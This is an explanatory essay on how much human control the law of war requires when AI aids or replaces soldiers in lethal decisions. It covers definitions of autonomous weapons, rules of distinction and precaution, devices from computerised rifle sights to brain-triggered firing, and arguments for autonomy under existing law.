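# Human control over lethal force when AI aids or acts for soldiers

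## Who decides to fire: basic terms and the law of killing in war

The debate over human control of lethal force is about how much of a decision to kill must stay with a person when machines do part of the work. Armies already field or test equipment that finds people in a camera image, proposes targets or picks when a rifle fires. Some weapons choose what to strike after launch, with nobody approving the attack. States have discussed these self-targeting weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The law on whom a soldier may kill is older than most of this equipment and applies to all of it.

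A patrol hears a shot, and one of the soldiers sees a man in ordinary clothes on a hillside with a rifle at his shoulder. He may be a fighter who has just fired at the patrol, or a herder who has just killed a wolf that took one of his goats. The example comes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) takes it up in a legal study of weapons that soldiers would fire by brain signal. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) uses a short version to show that people who think fast build a confident story from the evidence they can see and do not look for what is missing. A look around the hillside might have revealed the wolf. Because the example involves no machine, people who distrust tired soldiers can use it as readily as people who distrust software.

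### The steps of a shot

To kill a man on a hillside, a soldier has to take several separate steps. She has to detect him, meaning notice that a person is there. She has to identify him, meaning work out whether he is an enemy fighter, a civilian or a wounded man out of the fight. Then she chooses him as her target, which is a separate decision because she may leave even an enemy fighter alone. Finally, she chooses the moment and fires. She can call off the attack until she fires, and for some time afterwards if she is using a slower weapon, such as a missile that accepts new orders in flight.

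A machine can take over any one of these steps without the others. Some rifle sights contain a computer that delays the shot until it predicts a hit, so the soldier chooses the target and the sight determines when the rifle fires. Recognition software can detect a possible target and leave the soldier to identify it. A device that reads a soldier's brain signals could fire when her brain recognises a threat, before she is aware of recognising it. A human brain would then have identified the target, but nobody would have consciously decided to shoot. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee that putting AI into a weapon usually redistributes functions between people and machine, and seldom hands all of them to the machine.

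Some functions matter more than others. Enemark calls only target selection and firing "critical", and is largely unworried by a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself while a person does the targeting. But the herder's life depends on identification. Software that flags the herder may have correctly recognised the outline of a rifle, but as Enemark points out, the outline does not show who is carrying it or why.

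In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, US delegates sorted the military uses of such technology into three kinds. A machine may help carry out a strike on a target that a commander or operator has already chosen, inform a person's decision, or select and attack targets that the operator did not specifically have in mind when switching it on. Software of the second kind, which proposes or ranks targets and leaves the attack to a person, is called a decision-support system.

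Lawyers and soldiers describe the person's remaining role with the image of a loop. In Koecke's account, a person in the loop gives the command to fire. A person on the loop supervises while the machine gives the command, and can step in. With a person out of the loop, the machine needs nobody for the command at all. Sharkey grades the same ground more finely, in five levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
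2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects one target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement.

Levels one to three all count as "in the loop", so the phrase doesn't distinguish between soldiers who have done very different amounts of thinking. It covers both a soldier who has watched the hillside for an hour and one who presses "approve" when a box appears around the man.

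The Pentagon expects its own practice to move along this scale. In April 2026 it approved an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine. Bloomberg's reporters read the document, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates the action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions."

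### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most influential definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A weapon that can do this is autonomous even if people wrote its software, set the type of target and chose the place and time of launch. It is still autonomous if a supervisor can override it, since the directive treats such a weapon as a supervised type of autonomous weapon.

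The definition excludes weapons whose operator has already picked the particular target. US delegates illustrated this boundary in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) with a missile that can recognise tanks. Under US practice, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires at it. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds.

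The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva is drafting its own characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technical components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while it carries out those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or if its users can employ it without killing anyone. The group reserved the right to change the wording and to exclude certain types of system later.

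The two definitions overlap heavily. The Geneva draft has no counterpart to "once activated" and depends instead on whether a person intervenes in the three tasks themselves. It also adds "identify", which the American wording omits, and that word has caused disagreement. In November 2024 the experts had provisionally agreed on "identify and/or select", so a weapon qualified by doing either (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If a weapon must do both, it could fall outside the definition because people had identified the possible targets, even though the machine alone decided which of them to attack. One delegation raised this worry in a session that the United Nations transcribed, siding with Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland. It also wanted to drop "lethal", arguing that humanitarian law protects people from injury as well as death, and protects objects too. Both definitions include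 selection. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the core of the matter.

On the last evening of their final session, in September 2026, the experts had still not settled how much a person must have decided before a weapon falls outside the definition. According to a United Nations machine transcript, the chair stated an understanding for the record before they adopted their text. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever purpose it was designed for. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the machine works out which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls under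 the definition. So if the soldier sends a drone against six men she has been watching, she has fixed the group. If she sends it to look for armed men in the valley, the drone selects the targets, and the herder may be among them. It is less clear how the capability test applies to the American missile. Read literally, the test would cover the missile even when an operator aims it at a single tank, though the language on specific groups suggests otherwise.

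The experts adopted their non-binding text by consensus on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text keeps a characterization of autonomous weapons and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Russia, the United States and others had succeeded in removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A campaign group told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, that three years of work had been "substantially diluted" in the last hours. In November the CCW's review conference gave the experts a further mandate for 2027 and 2028, Anews reported, so the wording may change again.

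Governments argue over how to define autonomous weapons because the definition decides which weapons any new rule would cover. Enemark contrasts the American definition, which covers some existing weapons, with an older British one that reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon met that test, so the UK Ministry of Defence could easily say that it operated no lethal autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in a US security journal, argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and then misjudge what the law demands of them. A broad definition does not by itself ban anything. The December draft prohibits systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, while other weapons that fit its definition must meet requirements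 such as testing, training and a means of deactivation.

The American wording may change too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit the human judgment of commanders and operators.

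### Whom a soldier may kill

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds soldiers whatever equipment they carry. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Turkey, are not parties to the Protocol, but its central rules on targeting also bind them as customary law.

The rule of distinction governs identification. Soldiers may direct attacks only at military targets, and the only people who qualify are enemy combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Civilians who join in lose their protection while they are taking part and regain it afterwards. Carrying a rifle or shooting a wolf does not by itself count as taking part. Uniforms would settle most cases, but the man on the hillside wears none, so soldiers have to judge him more by his actions than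 by what he is holding.

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a soldier who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The article does not specify how much doubt triggers the rule, and no soldier in a firefight is ever perfectly certain, so there is room for disagreement. But a machine that fired on anyone who looked more like a fighter than a civilian would break the rule, because it would fire even when there was considerable doubt.

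Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule protects people near the target, such as a child walking behind a real fighter. It does not protect a herder whom the soldier has mistaken for a fighter, because she counts him as the target and leaves him out of the expected civilian harm.

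The duty of precaution in Article 57 protects him better. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A soldier behind a wall with time to spare can be expected to look for the goats, but less is required of one under accurate fire, who has less time to look. This rule makes delay and the ability to stop legally relevant.

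The law protects fighters who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender or wounds, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. If the man on the hillside drops his rifle and raises his hands, the soldier may no longer shoot him, whatever he did a minute earlier. His status can change between the choice of target and the shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists wounded and surrendering fighters, along with civilians, among the people whom autonomous weapons would put at risk.

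States also have a duty before any fighting starts. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must conduct a weapon review to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Koecke holds that the review concerns the weapon's normal or expected use, including whether its operators can still apply distinction and proportionality. States carry out the reviews themselves, in good faith, and nobody can oblige them to disclose the outcome. Some states review weapons without a treaty obligation. The United States set up formal reviews as early as 1947, according to the ICRC casebook on the law of war.

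The December draft from Geneva restates an assumption behind all these rules, that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Only the people who build, buy, order and use a scope or a drone can break the law, so any duty to doubt or to verify must fall on them.

The law of war also permits killing that would be a crime in peacetime. A soldier may shoot an enemy combatant because he is one, even if he is asleep or walking away, unless he is hors de combat. Police officers work under human rights law, which the ICRC summarises as allowing force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. They may kill deliberately only to stop an imminent threat to life, and only if nothing milder would stop it. Proportionality in war means weighing harm to bystanders against military gain, whereas in policing it means weighing the force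 used on a person against the danger that person poses. A police officer who saw the man on the hillside aim at a wolf would have no ground to shoot him, even if the man belonged to an armed group.

Soldiers who run a checkpoint or control a crowd are often doing police work, and the stricter standard for law enforcement then applies to them, even in a war zone. The ICRC fears that weapons built to attack people in war would spread to law enforcement, where their use would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

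Nearly everyone in the debate accepts these rules. People disagree about how much of the work of identifying and choosing targets a human must do to satisfy them, and whether a machine that made fewer errors than a frightened soldier could lawfully do it instead. They also disagree about whether someone who only approves or vetoes a machine's choice has enough time and independence to notice its mistakes. Some think existing law is enough, while others want states to add limits, up to a ban on weapons that select people as targets.

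## Equipment that acts for the soldier, from aiming aids to brain signals

### Scopes that time the shot

Hitting a small drone with a rifle is largely a problem of timing. The drone crosses the shooter's view in a fraction of a second, and a soldier who fires slightly early or late misses. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes a family of rifle sights, called SMASH, that time the shot for the soldier.

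The sight clamps onto a standard rifle and contains a camera and a small computer. Once the soldier finds a target through the sight and locks on, the computer tracks the target as it moves and calculates where the rifle has to point. The soldier then squeezes the trigger, but the system releases the shot only when it calculates that the rifle is aligned for a hit, according to Defence Blog's *Smart Shooter wins $5.8M U.S. Marines AI rifle scope deal*.

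The US Army tried a version weighing about 1.1 kilograms, the SMASH 2000L, on its carbines during an exercise in Germany. According to heise online's *Smash 2000L*, this model can also scan the sky, detect small aircraft and suggest when to fire. The computer predicts where the target will be, and a drone can swerve while the bullet is in the air, so the article overstates the system's reliability when it says that the soldier can fire only if a hit is guaranteed. The soldier can also switch off the trigger lock and shoot at her own discretion, according to RTVI's *Прицел с интеллектом* (2026), a Russian-language report.

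The man on the hillside could surrender after the soldier squeezes the trigger but before the rifle fires. If she notices, she can still swing the barrel away, because the computer won't release a shot that it calculates will miss. If she doesn't notice, the rifle fires at a moment she did not choose. This hardly matters when the target is a drone. When the target is a person, how much it matters depends on the length of the delay, which varies with how steadily she keeps the rifle on him.

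Under the American directive, a rifle with this sight is not an autonomous weapon, because the soldier has chosen the individual target. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) reports Smart Shooter's position that the decision to fire remains with the operator. That is accurate for choosing the target and committing to shoot, but less accurate for the moment of firing.

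Besides selling the sight for use against drones, Smart Shooter (2025) recommends it on its website to special forces facing a gunman who hides behind a hostage. The shooter selects the gunman in the sight and pulls the trigger, with the "reassurance" that the shot will come only when the computer finds the best moment. Elsewhere on the site, the company advertises "One Shot, One Hit" and tells police forces that the sights prevent accidental hits on innocent civilians.

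These are sales claims, and the site gives no test results to support them. Part of the reasoning is sound, since a rifle that fires fewer stray bullets should hit fewer bystanders. But the calculation the company describes concerns the barrel and the chosen target. It has no step for recognising the hostage, anticipating that she will struggle or working out where the bullet goes after passing through the gunman. Better aim also doesn't help a soldier identify a target. If a soldier mistakes the herder for a fighter and locks onto him, the sight makes the herder more likely to die.

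American forces have so far bought SMASH mainly to shoot down drones. The Army signed a $13.4 million contract in May 2025 and a follow-on for $10.7 million, with delivery due in the third quarter of 2026, RTVI reports. The Marine Corps bought the sights as a stopgap for troops on foot. Roaten's *USMC to buy Smart Shooter fire control for interim capability* described a plan to buy 84 kits before the Corps had formally approved the requirement. A later order came to $3.4 million, with options that could raise it to about $5.8 million. The Navy signed for $1.8 million in early June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Smart Shooter wins $5.8 million contract with US Marine Corps*. A Pentagon task force on small drones spent $6.1 million on 210 sights and one system from another maker to protect American bases, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Smart Shooter, AeroVironment win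 JIATF-401 C-UAS contracts*.

In September 2026 the same task force signed a three-year agreement with Smart Shooter worth up to $150 million, though Globes notes that it does not commit the Pentagon to buying anything like that amount. The agreement was one of ten with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion, of which officials had obligated only $50 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026). The rest depended on Congress. Smart Shooter says that the US military already uses thousands of the sights, and that Israeli, British and German forces have them too.

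### Displays that mark threats

A helmet display adds information to what the soldier sees, and it may label an object that software has classed as a threat. It affects a step before firing but has no part in firing the weapon.

In 2018 the US Army chose Microsoft for a ten-year, $22 billion project to adapt the company's augmented-reality headset for combat, according to Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye's Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging*. Soldiers complained about its weight and shape, and some said it made them nauseous (DefenseScoop, 2026). Anduril, an American defence company, took over the work in 2025, shortly before the Army moved to a new programme called Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril, Rivet and the American arm of the Israeli firm Elbit are now building competing versions.

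In Anduril's design, the soldier sees a map, routes and the positions of nearby drones in front of her eyes. Computer vision recognises threats such as enemy trucks or artillery, according to РБК-Україна's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The soldier gives orders in ordinary speech, such as calling for the evacuation of a wounded comrade, and commercial language models convert her words into commands for the equipment. The developers hope she will later be able to give orders silently, with eye movements and light taps.

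Trucks and artillery are relatively easy cases. An enemy howitzer is a military target whoever is standing next to it, so software that recognises its shape has done most of the identification. The same software could learn to recognise a man with a rifle, but that would not show whether he was a fighter or a herder. The marker over his head would still look the same as the one over the howitzer.

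Rivet has delivered 70 prototypes of its smart glasses to the Army. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, wants soldiers to use the glasses to direct AI agents that control robots and drones. In an interview for Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026), Marra gave the example of a soldier who tells a drone that there is a target over a hill and asks it to circle and send back video. This is reconnaissance, and the soldier sees the video before anyone shoots, but the soldier has called something a target before the drone has looked at it.

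None of these displays is in general service. Soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tested Anduril's first version in August 2026, and the company plans to supply hundreds of upgraded prototypes for tests from early 2027. The Army may choose between the suppliers in 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*, and mass production is not expected before then. Elbit promised soldiers who "understand first, decide in milliseconds" when it announced its $120.5 million contract, in a statement that Soldier Systems (2026) carried in March. Former soldiers and analysts at RAND, an American research institute, fear instead that a soldier who is listening to the radio, reading graphics and watching her surroundings all at once may lose concentration and understand less.

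### Brain signals as a warning

When a person is watching for something and it appears, the brain produces a distinctive electrical wave roughly 300 milliseconds later. Neuroscientists call this wave the P300 because it is a positive voltage that appears at about that delay. Electrodes in a cap can record it through the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG).

Experimenters often evoke the wave by rapid serial visual presentation. They show a person a series of pictures, commonly one every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and ask her to look for a particular kind of object. She does not have to press or say anything. A computer examines the brain recording after each picture and flags the pictures that produced the wave.

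DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a threat detector on this principle between 2008 and 2012, in a programme called the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS). DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012) describes three components. A 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod filmed a 120-degree view of the landscape. Software searched the video for possible threats but flagged far too many, since a passing bird or a swaying branch could trigger it. A soldier in an EEG cap then viewed the flagged images at about ten a second, and the computer kept those that the soldier's brain had responded to.

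The design uses software to scan a wide area and a person to pick out the real threats. According to DARPA, adding the person cut false alarms from 810 an hour to five. The agency tested the kit in the Arizona desert, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country in California, then passed the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab. The kit was a prototype that only gave warnings, so a soldier still had to look, decide and fire in the usual way.

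The US Army Research Laboratory has since moved the experiments closer to a decision to shoot. In a 2017 study that Koecke cites, participants had to engage armed people and spare unarmed ones, and they made some mistakes. The laboratory's scientists have also trained neural networks on brain waves from people looking for targets. *EEGNet* (Lawhern and colleagues, 2018) used recordings from volunteers who watched two outdoor scenes a second and pressed a button whenever a person or a vehicle appeared. The network learned to detect, from the recordings alone, when the volunteers had seen one.

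In this kind of research, a "target" is whatever the experimenter has asked people to look for. The brain's response shows that the viewer has noticed something that fits the instruction. It does not show whether anyone may attack it. A soldier told to look for rifles would respond to the herder's rifle too. She might then see the goats and change her mind, but a computer that acted on her first response would not wait for her to do so.

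### Firing by brain signal

CT2WS used the brain's response to call for attention. A brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands, could instead use that response to fire a weapon. Koecke's legal study describes two hypothetical ways armies might do this. In both, a soldier with a brain implant remotely controls an unmanned ground vehicle that carries a machine gun and a 360-degree camera.

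Mode A uses an active interface, which responds to a command the user intends. The soldier looks around through the camera, finds a target and decides to fire. She then imagines pressing a button with her right hand. The computer recognises the brain activity that goes with this imagined movement, and the gun fires. She does everything that a soldier with a trigger does except move her finger, and she can hesitate for as long as she likes. Koecke concedes that this saves only a little time, because the soldier still has to make a conscious effort to attack.

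Mode B uses a reactive interface, which picks up automatic responses. The computer shows the soldier a rapid series of pictures of the vehicle's surroundings, and her task is still to find lawful targets. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after a picture appears, her brain responds to any target in it, before she is aware of having seen one. The computer detects that response and fires the gun at once, so she may become aware of the man on the hillside only after the gun has fired.

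The soldier in Mode B can disconnect from the system whenever she wants, but she cannot call off a particular shot. The brain response that fires the gun is also the earliest sign that she has reacted, so she has no earlier chance to stop it. Koecke therefore concludes that Mode B would be unlawful and Mode A would not.

Ordinary object-detection software can process a video frame in a few hundredths of a second, so Koecke is wrong to write that the brain responds to a target much faster than any computer could. Mode B would be faster than a soldier who thinks before she shoots, but not faster than a gun that aims and fires using its own software. Any advantage over such a gun would have to come from better recognition by a person who had no chance to reflect on what she recognised.

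There is official interest in this kind of control. Koecke cites a US patent, granted jointly to DARPA and Duke University, for a device that acquires neural signals. The patent lists weapons among the things the device might control. According to the introduction to a 2025 post by Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, the United States and China are already field-testing brain interfaces. The post names no trial, so it is weak evidence that anyone has connected such an interface to a gun.

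Gielas also describes uses that would strengthen a soldier's control. A passive interface, which monitors the brain without taking commands from it, could detect that one soldier was overloaded and pass a decision to a less stressed one. The brain also produces a rapid signal when a person sees a machine make a mistake, and experimenters have used that signal to correct the behaviour of robots. In principle it could help stop an attack, but it would have the same problem as Mode B: the signal comes only after the person has seen the error, and by then the gun may have fired.

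### Moving the finger

A computer can also move a person's hand through electrical muscle stimulation. Electrodes on the skin pass a current into a muscle and make it contract, so a finger bends whether or not the person meant to bend it. The best-known experiment on speeding up reactions this way came from researchers who study how people interact with computers, not from military work, and no army is known to have fitted the technique to a weapon.

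Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked people to tap as soon as they saw a visual cue, stimulated their muscles at different delays after it, and had them report whether the movement felt like their own. Very early stimulation produced the fastest taps, but people felt the machine had moved them. When stimulation came about 160 milliseconds after the cue, the finger moved some 80 milliseconds sooner than it would have unaided, and people still tended to feel they had started the movement themselves.

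In 2021, Kasahara and a larger group reported that people who had trained with stimulation timed to preserve this feeling reacted about 8 milliseconds faster after the electrodes came off. Earlier or later stimulation did not produce this gain. In 2023, Veillette, Lopes and Nusbaum adjusted the timing for each participant while recording brain activity. Activity soon after the stimulation helped predict which movements people would claim as their own.

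A soldier's report that she pulled the trigger would normally settle who fired, but with a device like this she could be sincere and still wrong about what moved her finger first. The experiment was much simpler than combat. Participants had one cue and one response, and they intended to tap every time, so the current only made them tap sooner. A soldier looking at the hillside may not yet have decided to shoot, and 160 milliseconds is too short for her to find out about the wolf.

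### Weapons that fire on a sensed presence

The oldest weapons that need nobody to fire them, such as anti-personnel mines, contain no software. A soldier lays a mine and leaves, and it explodes when someone puts pressure on the fuse or pulls a tripwire, perhaps years later. That person may be a fighter or a child. The soldier chooses where to lay the mine, but nobody identifies the victim, and nobody can prevent the explosion unless someone has found and cleared the mine first.

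A sentry gun uses cameras or heat sensors instead of a mine's fuse, and aims at whatever they detect. Its sensors can tell a person from an animal and, unlike a mine, it can keep a human operator involved. South Korea installed one such gun, Samsung's SGR-A1, on trial along its border with North Korea in 2010. It detects people who approach, can challenge them by loudspeaker, and alerts a soldier in a control room. Press accounts differed on whether it could also fire without an order. Israel has guarded the edge of Gaza with machine guns that soldiers operate remotely from control rooms.

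Smart Shooter has put its fire-control technology into a station of this type, the SMASH Hopper 5000. It stands on a tripod or a vehicle, and the operator controls it from a safe distance, RTVI reports. The computer still times the shot, but the soldier now sees the target only on a screen.

Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount made by the American company Allen Control Systems, goes further. The company fits it with existing machine guns, such as the M240 used by American infantry. Its cameras watch for drones without emitting radar signals that an enemy could trace, according to il Giornale's *Il "cannone robot" dei Marines contro gli sciami di droni*. Software detects, identifies and tracks the drone, then points the gun. The system then presents the target to an operator for approval, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*. The operator gives the order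 to fire, and the mount keeps adjusting its aim.

The Marine Corps chose Bullfrog in July 2026 for a mobile air-defence system that travels on two light off-road vehicles, under an initial prototype contract worth $6.2 million. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that the Army and Navy already use Bullfrog. Its appeal is partly cost, as its maker says that shooting down a drone can cost as little as $10, while some interceptor missiles cost about $4 million. In September the company received one of the Pentagon's ten counter-drone agreements, with a ceiling of $500 million.

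The Marines bought Bullfrog to shoot at drones, but company footage shows it switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and the company acknowledges that it can identify and target people. The company says Bullfrog has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous attacks on people. By this account, the operator decides when to fire and can stop an attack by not giving the order. Once she gives it, the M240 can fire up to 850 rounds a minute, about 14 a second, so a single approval may release many bullets before she can reconsider.

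Bullfrog does not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it has to wait for a person's order before every attack. Allen Control Systems nevertheless calls it an "autonomous weapon system" in its announcement, and JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, presents it as an example of fielded hardware in the Pentagon's category.

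The label could still become accurate without any change to the gun. Bullfrog's software already detects, tracks and aims, so a person only has to give the order to fire. If a software setting is what requires that order, anyone who can change the setting can remove the requirement. That matters if states follow the Geneva chair's view that a weapon's capability determines whether it meets the definition.

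The table compares the equipment in its normal use.

| Equipment | Who picks the target | Who picks the moment | Who can stop the shot | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH scope | Soldier | Computer, once the soldier squeezes the trigger | Soldier, until the computer releases the shot | In service with American, Israeli and other forces |
| Helmet display | Soldier, who may see threats that software has marked | Soldier | Soldier | Prototypes in US Army tests |
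| CT2WS | Soldier, after a warning | Soldier | Soldier | Prototype; DARPA ended its tests by 2012 |
| Brain interface, Mode A | Soldier | Soldier, by imagining a button press | Soldier, until she imagines the press | Proposal |
| Brain interface, Mode B | Soldier's brain, before she is aware of it | Computer, when it detects the brain response | Nobody, though the soldier can disconnect beforehand | Proposal |
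| Muscle stimulation | Nobody; the experiment had a single cue | Computer, slightly ahead of the person | Nobody, once the current moves the finger | Civilian laboratory experiments |
| Landmine | Nobody; the soldier who lays it picks only the place | The victim, by setting it off | Nobody | In use for generations |
| Remotely operated sentry gun | Operator, after sensors raise an alarm | Operator | Operator | Installed on the Korean and Gaza borders |
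| Bullfrog | Software proposes, operator approves | Operator, by ordering fire | Operator, by withholding the order | In use with the US Army and Navy; prototype contract with the Marines |

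## The case for machine assistance and autonomy under existing law

Some roboticists, officers and governments think armies should be free to use military AI, including weapons that select their own targets, under the law as it stands. They argue that machines would spare people whom frightened soldiers shoot, that enemies who fight at machine speed will kill soldiers who don't, and that states need no new treaty because the law already binds whoever uses a weapon. These arguments do not depend on each other. For example, an officer may be sure that only an automatic gun can stop a swarm of drones and still want a treaty on guns that fire at people.

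### Machines that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began making the humanitarian argument in the 2000s, in work that the US Army partly funded. He started from the conduct of human soldiers. When Army researchers surveyed American troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting a civilian or damaging property. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin did not expect robots to behave perfectly, but he was convinced that "they can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of."

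A soldier who sees the man on the hillside has to weigh the chance that he is a herder against the chance that he will kill her if she waits. A robot can hold fire, move closer for a better look or even let him shoot first, because the army would lose at worst a machine. It also would not shoot to avenge a dead friend, as a soldier might.

Arkin adds that people under stress fit new evidence to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Arkin concludes that a machine might do the job better, while Sharkey, who draws a similar lesson from the herder and the wolf, concludes that people need time to deliberate.

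Arkin and his colleagues built software, which they called an ethical governor, to show how a robot could restrain itself. The governor checks each attack the robot proposes against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules for that mission, and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. Even if nothing forbids the attack, the robot may fire only if its orders require it to attack that target. The governor then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do least harm to civilians, and withholds fire if the expected harm is still too great. The team ran the software in simulations. The governor relies on what the robot's sensors report, so it would protect the herder only if another part of the system had already detected that he might be a herder.

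Arkin was more cautious than many who cite him. In 2013 he favoured a moratorium on using such weapons until they met the legal standard, as an alternative to a ban.

A robot's lack of fear removes one reason to shoot early, but people still set the level of certainty required before it fires. An army has an obvious reason to set that level low when the robot is guarding a platoon. Armies can also get much of the benefit without autonomy, because a soldier who operates an armed robot from a bunker can wait before shooting too. The argument about fear does not apply to equipment that a soldier wears or holds. Her life is still at stake when she looks through a SMASH sight, and a gun triggered by her brain's first response would be acting on a frightened person's reaction.

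The claim that accuracy protects civilians applies to more of the equipment. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on military and intelligence uses of AI, lists "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" among the benefits. As with the SMASH sight, fewer stray bullets should mean fewer dead bystanders, but better aim does not protect a herder whom the soldier has mistaken for a fighter. A commander who would have refused an attack as disproportionate with an inaccurate weapon may also lawfully order it with an accurate one, so harm per attack could fall while the number of attacks rises. Supporters can reply that each extra attack would be lawful under existing law.

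### Fighting at machine speed

The military argument is easiest to accept for missile defence. A ship's crew facing several incoming missiles may not have time to approve each interception, and navies have used guns that can fire automatically in this role for decades. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Brennan Deveraux (2026) calls such protection a generally accepted battlefield necessity, but prefers to describe it as people and machines working in a team and keeps the term "autonomous weapon" for other missions.

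Soldiers on land face the same problem with cheap drones. If thirty arrive together, the unit can shoot down no more than one operator can check. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine goes beyond defence. According to NDTV, it states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

Autonomy would also help when the enemy jams radio signals, because a drone that needs a person's approval for each attack then becomes useless or has to turn back. Deveraux notes that current US policy requires a weapon that cannot finish its task within set limits to get new instructions or stop, and that this burdens units whose communications are failing. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary whom Deveraux quotes, argues that requiring direct control over every part of an attack would be impractical and overburden operators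 in combat.

The Pentagon is reorganising around unmanned weapons and plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange," meaning that American forces should destroy expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines and avoid the reverse.

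Advocates of machine autonomy sometimes overstate what the need for speed justifies. Shooting down a missile or drone in two seconds is no precedent for shooting a person that quickly, because the person may be a civilian and that has to be checked first. The argument that a country needs autonomous weapons because its adversaries will have them also has a weakness, since every government can make it about every other, and it sets no limit on how far any of them should go.

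### Law that binds people, whatever they use

The legal argument starts from the premise that humanitarian law puts duties on people and leaves them a choice of tools. A soldier has the same duties whether she fires a rifle or launches a drone that picks its own targets. If she sends such a drone into a valley where herders carry rifles, knowing that it can't tell them from fighters, she breaks the existing rule of distinction, and no new treaty is needed to make her act illegal.

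Deveraux recounts an example that US delegates gave in 2018, in which an army programs an autonomous weapon to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a military objective, so an attack there resembles artillery fire on the same ground. Gunners do not approve the exact spot where every shell lands, and artillery is still regarded as lawful. A treaty requiring a person to approve each target would forbid this use of the weapon even if it endangered no civilians. On this view, new rules would either repeat existing law or prohibit attacks that it rightly allows.

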